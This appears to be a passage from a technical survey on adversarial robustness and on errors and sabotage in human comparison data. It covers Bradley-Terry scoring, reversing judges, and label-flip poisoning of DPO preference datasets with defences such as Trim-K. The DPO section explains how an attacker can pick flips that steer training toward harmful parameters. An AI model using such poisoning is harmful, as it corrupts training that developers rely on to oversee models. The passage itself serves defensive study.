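ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Researchers call these images "natural adversarial examples", but the name can be misleading because no attacker searched for weaknesses in the network being tested. A network that improves on ImageNet-A copes better with unusual photographs, but it may still fail when an attacker adjusts the pixels.

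AligNet's training gives little reason to expect protection from such attacks. It compares unaltered photographs, so it can move the features of lizards towards those of other animals without controlling how the features change when someone slightly alters a lizard photograph. A natural extension would be to add attacked copies to the sets of three. Given a photograph of a horse, an attacked copy of that photograph and a photograph of a deer, people would usually pick the deer as the odd one out, and the student would have to do the same. As in adversarial training, new attacks would have to be made against the student as it changes, or it would learn to resist only old ones.

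### Human-likeness and robustness in 118 networks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether human-like features are enough to protect a network by checking whether the more human-like of 118 existing networks were also harder to attack. They used 106 benchmarks. Some compare a network's features with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They averaged the scores in each group of benchmarks and attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at L∞ limits between 0.25/255 and 1/255.

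| Average score | Largest share of the variation in robust accuracy that it explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 13% | 0.36 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 7% | 0.27 |
| Performance on engineering tasks | 27% | 0.52 |

Similarity to human behaviour, the group closest to what AligNet trains, was the weakest predictor of robustness. The relation was statistically significant only at the smallest limit. At the larger limits, many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy.

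A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did. The best predictors concerned texture and shape, for example whether a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests a different class. With 106 benchmarks and three limits there are 318 correlations, and about 16 would look significant by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the best predictors all measured related things.

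These are correlations among existing networks, so they can't show how training a network to use shape more would affect its robustness. Some other property could make networks both more robust and more reliant on shape. The attack limits were also very small, at most a quarter of the 4/255 that many studies use. Hoak and colleagues chose them to spread out the networks' accuracies, since larger attacks would have brought most of them close to 0%.

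The researchers had to leave out seven networks with a front end that imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack couldn't run on them. They suspect that these networks hide the gradients that attacks rely on, which can make a network look more robust than it is. This is a reason to distrust some earlier claims of robustness.

### Training on what different people see

A class label leaves out how sure people are. If 35 of 50 people call a blurry photograph a deer and 15 call it a horse, the usual label is "deer", but a network could instead learn the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected such distributions for the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph.

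These answers are class labels rather than comparisons, but together they show which classes people find closest for a given image. The loss is

$$-\sum_{c} p_{\text{human}}(c \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

where c runs over the classes. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the shares of people who chose each class.

The researchers took networks of eight designs already trained on CIFAR-10's ordinary training set. They trained two versions of each further on extra photographs, one with the usual labels and the other with the human distributions. Then they attacked both versions with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 4/255.

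| Attack | Usual labels | Human distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, average accuracy of eight designs | 21% | 25% |
| Many steps, accuracy | 0% | 1% |

The gain under the single-step attack was uneven. One design improved from 24% to 35%, while another fell from 22% to 19%. Under the many-step attack, neither kind of label gave useful protection. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the networks' loss rose more slowly and levelled off sooner with human distributions. But a network can have a lower loss without being more accurate if it is less confident in its wrong answers.

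The study did not use AutoAttack, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because a stronger attack within the same limit could only lower the 1%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar result for image classifiers in general. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%.

Human distributions helped more on unaltered photographs. In a separate experiment that trained networks from scratch, they raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on new CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical ones, such as zebras in the class "horse". Most of the human uncertainty was in about 30% of the photographs, so a later project could save money by collecting many labels only for those.

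Label distributions might be more useful inside adversarial training, which normally keeps an image's original label even when an attack has changed its class. People could label a sample of the attacked images, and training could replace the original label with the share of people who chose each class. The experiments with CIFAR-10H did not test this combination, because all their human labels were for unaltered photographs.

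### Comparing candidate classes

A person may find it easier to choose between two classes than to pick from a long list. In *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022) study questions such as "Which label fits this image better, horse or deer?" With k classes, k − 1 such comparisons are enough to find the best label, because the label chosen in each comparison is then compared with the next class.

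Yona and colleagues prove that learning from the full order of the classes for each image, which all its comparisons together give, may be no better than learning from the best label alone. They prove this for classes that lie in order along a line, such as age groups that a program predicts from one measurement. To learn where "30 to 39" ends and "40 to 49" begins, the program needs examples close to that boundary, and the true label already shows which side of it those examples are on. With randomly drawn examples, the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to k/ε, where ε is the allowed error rate, whether the program gets one label per example or the full order.

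Comparisons are more useful if the program can select them. Suppose there are ten age groups in a known order, and the program must place each of the nine boundaries between them at one of about 1,000 positions. It can have a person judge whether the example at the middle position fits the younger or the older of two neighbouring groups, then repeat this in the half that still contains the boundary. Each boundary takes ten comparisons, so 90 are enough. If the program instead used nine comparisons to find the full label of each example, it could need up to 810, though somewhat fewer in practice because one label can help to place several boundaries.

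Leaving aside smaller factors, the number of comparisons for classes on a line grows as k log(1/ε) if the program requests comparisons only between neighbouring classes, and as k² log(1/ε) if it uses comparisons to find full labels. The saving depends on how many classes share a boundary. With images, horses may border on deer, dogs and several other classes, and the program may lack information about which classes are neighbours.

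For such cases, Yona and colleagues give a practical version that uses comparisons only between neighbouring classes whose scores are close for the image. They train the network on each comparison with the Bradley-Terry loss. In tests with 345 categories of sketches, this took fewer comparisons than finding full labels, but the advantage shrank when more classes were neighbours. A computer model that never made mistakes supplied the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make errors.

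The researchers did not test attacks either, but the method suits attacked images in one respect. An attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, so it is often enough to ask people whether the image still fits its original class better than the new one. They would say that copy D of the horse photograph, with the repainted head, fits the new class better, and training would stop treating it as a horse. The question also needs a "neither" option, because some attacked images no longer show anything clear.

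### A training procedure from published parts

Of these approaches, only a limit on the attacks deals directly with what an attacker may do. A procedure that bases this limit on human comparisons could combine existing methods as follows:

1. A program attacks the current classifier in several ways and at several strengths, and keeps copies that fool it.
2. People see an original with 20 altered copies and pick the five that look closest to it.
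3. The program fits a perceptual distance to these choices.
4. Other people say whether an original and a copy look the same, and the developers use their answers to choose the limit.
5. The program trains the classifier against attacks within that limit.
6. New people judge new attacks on the trained classifier, using photographs that played no part in the earlier steps.

For the fit, each copy's score can be its negative distance from the original,

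$$s_i = -\,d_w(x, x_i)/\tau$$

where w stands for the weights of the distance and τ for how noisy people's choices are. The program then adjusts w and τ to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce formula for unordered top-K choices. If two copies are at distances 0.1 and 0.3 and τ is 0.1, for example, people should prefer the nearer one 88% of the time.

The same-or-different question in the fourth step is necessary because a top-K choice gives only an order. People who must pick five copies will do so even if all 20 look obviously altered. The developers should also set the limit using the strongest attack available. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed the strongest attack 14% of the time at an LPIPS limit of 0.25, 27% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. If no more than 15% of people should notice, the limit should be 0.25, although testing with a weaker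 attack would have led the developers to choose 0.5.

One round of fitting the distance and training the classifier is unlikely to be enough. The classifier trains against alterations that are small according to the distance, and some of those measurements will be wrong. An attacker can look for these errors, much as a language model learns to exploit the errors of a reward model. If people notice the new attacks more often than the limit was meant to allow, the program should add those images to the comparisons and fit the distance again. Starting from a distance that is itself hard to attack, such as one based on the robust versions of CLIP that Croce and colleagues trained, would also help.

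Researchers have tested most of these steps separately. Salamati and colleagues had people pick the five images closest to an original from up to 20 attacked versions, but used only ten originals. Several projects have fitted distances to pairwise choices between altered images, and the same calculation should work for top-K choices. PAT trains classifiers against attacks within a perceptual limit, although its distance used no human answers. For the last step, *SCOOTER* tests whether people can spot alterations, and Bartoldson and colleagues had people relabel successful attacks. None of these studies, the latest from 2026, runs the whole sequence, so there is no direct evidence that the steps work together.

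The gain from human choices could be small. Fitting LPIPS's weights to people's comparisons improved its agreement with people's judgments by only about one percentage point over equal weights. A sensible first experiment would therefore train two classifiers that differ only in their distance, one using equal weights and the other fitted to top-K choices. The limits on the two distances should allow equally visible alterations. If the classifiers then have the same robust accuracy, measured against labels from new people, the second and third steps aren't worth doing.

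### What one round would cost

Suppose the developers use 1,000 photographs for the top-K choices and show each set of copies to three people. For the limit, ten people each judge 200 photographs at five distances. In the retest, ten people label each of 1,000 attacked photographs. The retest also has 150 people each rate 100 images as real or modified, which covers three attacks at the size *SCOOTER* recommends.

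| Task | Answers | Seconds per answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the closest 5 of 20 | 3,000 | 30 | 25.0 |
| Same or different | 10,000 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Class label | 10,000 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Real or modified | 15,000 | 5 | 20.8 |
| Total | 38,000 | | 72.2 |

The time for a class label comes from CIFAR-10H, whose participants labelled 200 photographs in about 15 minutes. The other times are assumptions. Careless participants raise the cost. If the developers must pay 1.6 people for every one who gives usable answers, they pay for about 116 hours, or $1,700 at $15 an hour. Peterson and colleagues spent about $3,900 on CIFAR-10H, but they paid only $6 an hour.

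A study of this size is not unusual. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) collected 16,500 answers from 330 people, who each judged whether 50 images had been altered.

The 3,000 top-K choices hold about as much information as 28,000 separate comparisons. At three seconds each, the comparisons would take about 23 hours, so the larger sets would save no time here. They would save time if people needed less than 28 seconds per set, or if separate comparisons of such similar images took more than three seconds each.

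Computing costs less than collecting the human judgments. Training one PAT network on ImageNet-100 took about five days on four graphics processors, or 480 processor-hours, which would cost $480 at an assumed price of $1 an hour. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) cut PAT's training time by at least half by using selected subsets of the data, with competitive accuracy on unseen attacks.

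The amount of human judging doesn't have to grow with the training set, because the distance can be applied to images that nobody has compared. The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes and would need roughly ten times as much computing, but the 72 hours of judging could stay the same if the sample of photographs is varied enough. Several rounds would multiply both the computing and the judging.

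### Text, sound and tables

For other kinds of input, the developers must first decide what should stay the same. Appearance is often the wrong thing to compare for text, because adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes how it looks but reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording can keep the meaning intact. People could instead pick the K rewritten sentences closest in meaning to the original, and a program could fit a distance to their choices. Appearance still matters when an attacker swaps letters for lookalike symbols. For such visual attacks, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) prefers a small user study to a learned preference model, because it is unclear how many answers the model would need.

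Sound is most similar to images, since people can listen to two recordings and say whether they differ. Distances such as DPAM are already based on such judgments and could replace LPIPS. A speech recogniser needs a further check, because a change can be clearly audible and still leave every word understandable. Developers would therefore ask people both which recording sounds closest and what words they heard.

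A table has no natural appearance. In a loan application, changing an income from 30,000 to 31,000 and changing the number of previous defaults from 0 to 1 each alter a single entry, but a lender would interpret them very differently. The limit on changes should depend on which entries an applicant can change or falsify, how much money or effort that would take, and whether the correct decision would stay the same. Loan officers or fraud investigators could compare changes on these points, for example by picking the five of 20 altered applications that would be easiest to pass off as genuine. A program can enforce some rules without human judgement, such as that a person's age can't fall from one year to the next.

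## Errors and sabotage in the comparisons themselves

Errors in the human comparisons also affect the classifier trained with them. If enough judges pick the copy with the repainted head as one of the closest to the original horse, the fitted distance will treat that change as small, and the classifier will learn to ignore it.

### Four sources of wrong answers

People sometimes pick the wrong item by mistake. They may also disagree, which looks like error when a program fits a single scale to everyone's answers, even though nobody has made a mistake. Their answers may change over time as they learn the task or get tired. Some people give false answers on purpose. Leaderboard votes are an obvious target, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even a leaderboard designed in good faith is vulnerable if it relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

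Suppose items A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair 100 times. The table shows the Bradley-Terry scores that fit the expected answers, with C's score fixed at 0.

| What goes wrong | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slips: people answer 30% of all questions at random | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Disagreement: for 20% of people, B scores 2 and A scores 1 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0 |
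| Learning: people see A and B first, and answer half of those questions at random | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Sabotage: an attacker reverses 45 answers that favoured A over B | 1.22 | 1.66 | 0 |

Random slips shrink all the gaps but keep the order. The attacker changes just as many answers, about 45 of the 300, but puts B first by changing only answers about A and B. Reversing 31 answers would have been enough in this example.

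Disagreement between people and learning during the task lead to almost the same scores, but they need different remedies. More practice before the real questions would reduce the effect of learning, but it wouldn't make people with different tastes agree. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record who gave each answer and when.

### Judges who answer in reverse

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study a simple form of sabotage. A share η of the answers comes from honest judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the rest comes from judges who follow it in reverse. If an honest judge picks A over B with probability p, the pooled answers favour A with probability

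$$q = \eta\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)$$

If η is known, a program can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{q - (1-\eta)}{2\eta - 1}$$

With 20% of answers from reversing judges, for example, a true rate of 73% appears as 64%, and the correction restores it. But it also magnifies chance variation, so the program needs more data. To find the exact top K of n items, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to

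$$\frac{n \log n}{(2\eta-1)^2\,\Delta_K^2}$$

where Δ_K is the gap in strength between the items in places K and K + 1, divided by the largest strength. Suh and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this, apart from a constant factor. If the bad judges toss coins instead of answering in reverse, η² replaces (2η − 1)². The table shows how many times as many comparisons each kind of judge makes necessary.

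| Share of answers from bad judges | They answer in reverse | They toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 25 | 2.8 |
| 45% | 100 | 3.3 |

In simulations with 1,000 items and K = 10, the number of comparisons needed for a 99% success rate closely followed the formula for reversed answers. The program was given η in these simulations. If η is unknown, the program can first estimate it from how answers to different pairs vary together. The number of comparisons proven sufficient then grows with 1/(2η − 1)⁴ and 1/Δ_K⁴, although a better method might need fewer. Suh and colleagues couldn't test this version because it used too much memory.

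If exactly half the answers come from reversing judges, q is 50% for every pair, whatever the scores are. With a record of who gave each answer, a program could sort the judges into two camps that contradict each other, but it couldn't tell which camp is honest, because reversing all the scores and swapping the camps would fit the data equally well. Identifying the honest camp takes outside information, such as a few questions with known answers or one trusted judge. If the camps differ in size, the method still has to assume that the larger one is honest.

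The correction also assumes that bad judges reverse their answers on every pair alike, so it wouldn't repair the sabotage in the first table, where the attacker reversed only answers about A and B. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) uses a similar model for top-K choices. A person's list of most important goals follows the Plackett-Luce model, but with probability ε the list comes from a version of their preferences with the goals shuffled.

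Some programs protect privacy with randomised response, which reverses each answer with a known probability so that nobody can be sure what a particular person chose. If that probability is 27%, the correction above still works but needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons. *SquareχPO* (2025) studies such privacy protection together with corruption, in which each answer has some probability of coming from a bad distribution. Corruption does more harm when it happens after the randomising. Randomising weakens false answers that are already in the data, along with the true ones, but it doesn't weaken false answers added later, and the correction then magnifies them.

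### Judges who improve over time

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study people whose errors shrink with experience. Their setting is a duelling bandit, in which a program repeatedly shows a person two options, observes the choice and uses it to select the next two. In round t, the person chooses a over a′ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\mu(a) - \mu(a') + c_t\big), \qquad |c_t| \le C\,t^{\rho-1}$$

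where μ is the true value of an option and σ turns differences in value into probabilities. The error c can point in any direction, including the worst one for the program, but its limit shrinks over time. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger ρ means slower improvement. With ρ = 0.75, the limit after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was at the start. With ρ = 0.5, it is a hundredth.

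The program tries to keep its regret low. Regret measures how much worse the displayed options are than the best one. If the best option would beat the two on display 60% and 70% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. It is zero if both are as good as the best. Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case, total regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as

$$d\,\max\{\sqrt{T},\ T^{\rho}\}$$

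where d is the number of features that describe an option. This holds even if the program knows ρ. Errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/√t therefore don't change the growth rate. With slower improvement they do. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors, √T is 100 and T^0.75 is 1,000.

Earlier researchers found the same growth rate for errors that need not shrink, so for a given total amount of error, steady improvement doesn't seem to make learning easier. The comparison is inexact because the earlier proofs cover other kinds of options and assume attackers who reverse answers outright.

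The team's algorithm, RoSMID, shows its current best guess beside a nearby option and uses the answer to estimate which direction is better. It takes smaller steps when people improve slowly. For 10,000 rounds, the steps with ρ = 0.75 are a tenth as large as those with ρ = 0.5. Its regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors, but only if ρ is known in advance and the value function has a single, clearly curved peak.

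If ρ is unknown, the developer has to choose the step size without it. Smaller steps make the algorithm more robust to corruption but increase regret when people answer honestly. In simulations with 100,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ, as the theory predicts. A program generated all the answers, so the simulations don't show how quickly real judges improve.

If judges improve with practice, a simple way to account for this with a fixed set of items is to give later answers more weight. Elo scores already do this, as *Leaderboard Hacking* notes, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit counts all answers equally. But if judges get tired, or an attacker arrives late, the extra weight on recent answers makes the scores worse.

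### Flipped labels in DPO

An attacker can also tamper with comparisons after people have made them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that an attacker swaps the preferred and rejected responses in up to K pairs of a DPO dataset.

Their analysis covers log-linear models, in which a response's log probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, minus a constant for each prompt. Let v be the difference between the two responses' features, and let σ(z) be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded preference. That pair contributes −β(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient. After a flip it contributes βσ(z)v, so the change is

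$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v = \beta v$$

If β is 1 and the model gives the preference a probability of 0.8, the contribution goes from −0.2v to 0.8v. At a probability of 0.3, it goes from −0.7v to 0.3v. The change is v in both cases, so it doesn't depend on the model's current parameters.

An attacker can use this to choose flips whose combined changes cancel the gradient at some harmful set of parameters, and training may then settle near those parameters. The defender can also use it to calculate the size of each possible change, β‖v‖, before training. An attacker can't hide a pair's impact by flipping it, because a flip only reverses the sign of v and leaves its size the same.

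Trim-K sorts the pairs by impact, removes the K with the highest impact and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to identify which pairs the attacker flipped. A softer version keeps every pair but gives those K less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the gradient. The limit has two parts, one from the flips that remain and one from the honest pairs that the defence discards.

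They tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the KL divergence from the model that DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better. The penalty keeps the model's parameters close to their starting values.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
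|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft version | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, a method for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K does very well against highest-impact flips, but this attack is its best case, because Trim-K removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining gap of 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs, and Trim-K worsens the result by the same amount on clean data if the developer wrongly expects an attack. On clean data, the soft version worsens the result by only 0.007, and the penalty alone by 0.069.

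Trim-K removed only 42% of the targeted flips and did worse than no defence. The correction for random flips, which resembles the one for reversing judges, performed best against random flips but worst against targeted ones. A defence that assumes the wrong kind of error can therefore be worse than using none.

Yang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on smaller samples of 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets. HH-RLHF, collected by Anthropic, contains comparisons of chatbot responses, and UltraFeedback contains AI judgements. The divergence here covers only two responses per prompt, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

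| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

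At 5%, none of these defences was better than plain DPO. At 30%, nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty, and trimming added little. The theory also doesn't apply directly to a full language model, where a flip's effect on the gradient changes during training, which may change how the pairs rank by impact.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead estimates a weight for every comparison. A weight of 1 means full trust, one half makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses it. This works only if most comparisons are reliable, since otherwise the method could discount or reverse any answer. It is also risky where tastes differ, because honest answers from a minority can look just like errors.

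### How much random noise training can absorb

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how independent random flips affect DPO and related methods, measured by how often the trained model ranks new pairs correctly. If the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters in the model's features, accuracy stays close to perfect until the flip rate ε nears 50%. If the clusters overlap, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². This is the same factor as for reversing judges, so a 25% flip rate requires about four times as much data as no flips.

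In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on statements about AI behaviour with some labels deliberately flipped. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average features of the two classes were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. A smaller model separated the classes less well and was less robust to flips. Developers could measure this separation before training to judge how much label noise they can tolerate.

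Im and Li cite estimates that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. If those errors were random, a large dataset could still be useful. Im and Li's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which labels to flip, and they expect the error to be larger in that case.

### Contaminated raters

Consistent distortions can do more damage than random ones. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict ratings from the scores of ten AI judges. The ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student and a professor. The researchers then replaced some of these characters with distorted versions.

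When 30% of the raters added random noise, the program still explained more than 50% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 58% without contamination. When half the raters were instead consistently too generous or too harsh, or squeezed their ratings from a 0–10 scale into 2–8, it explained less than 40%.

Comparisons should be largely immune to both consistent distortions, since neither changes the order of the items, though the experiment didn't test this.

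Disagreement among the characters also affected performance. The program explained about 70% of the variation when it learned the average rating of all 14 characters, and 58% when each rating came from one character picked at random. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the variety of preferences limited performance more than the method of combining judges did. But averaging also removes random noise, so disagreement doesn't explain the whole gain.

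### Checks on judges

Showing a judge the same pair twice, with the sides swapped, can reveal careless answers but not consistent lies. Someone who picks the same item 90% of the time will agree with themselves on 82% of such repeats, while someone who answers at random will agree on 50%. A judge who always picks the left-hand item will contradict themselves every time. If a judge's contradictions become rarer over time, that suggests the judge is learning. If judges are each consistent but contradict one another, they probably have different opinions rather than making mistakes.

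Attention checks, which have obvious answers, also catch judges who reverse everything. Suppose judges must get nine of ten two-choice checks right. Someone answering at random will pass about 1% of the time, and a careful judge who is right on 97% of checks will pass about 97% of the time. Failures are common, as in the pixel-norm study by Sen and colleagues. But a saboteur can pass by answering the checks honestly and lying only on close pairs.

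How often a judge agrees with others on the real questions is also evidence of that judge's reliability. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In such a group, a judge who answers at random would agree with the others about 50% of the time, and one who reverses every answer about 27%. A hundred shared questions are enough to tell these cases apart, since the margin of error is about 10 points. Low agreement may reflect an honest minority view, so it should lead to a closer look rather than automatic exclusion.

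A program can also estimate a separate table of errors for each judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 simulated items by adding a fifth judge, who always answered "A", to a group of four ordinary judges. The program's error table for that judge captured this habit, and the average uncertainty about the items rose only from 0.8176 to 0.8177. This is an easy case, since a saboteur who lies only about a few items would leave a much fainter pattern.

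Capping each judge's share of the answers limits the damage from sabotage even if nobody detects it. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that no judge may give more than 5 of the 100 answers about a pair. One saboteur who reverses five answers then reduces the gap between A and B from 1 to about 0.8, and putting B first would take at least seven saboteurs. Close contests need more protection, because Huang and colleagues found that a handful of votes can decide them. Researchers can test for such cases by refitting the scores without each judge in turn and treating any order that changes as undecided. Both the cap and this test require a way to stop one person from posing as several judges.
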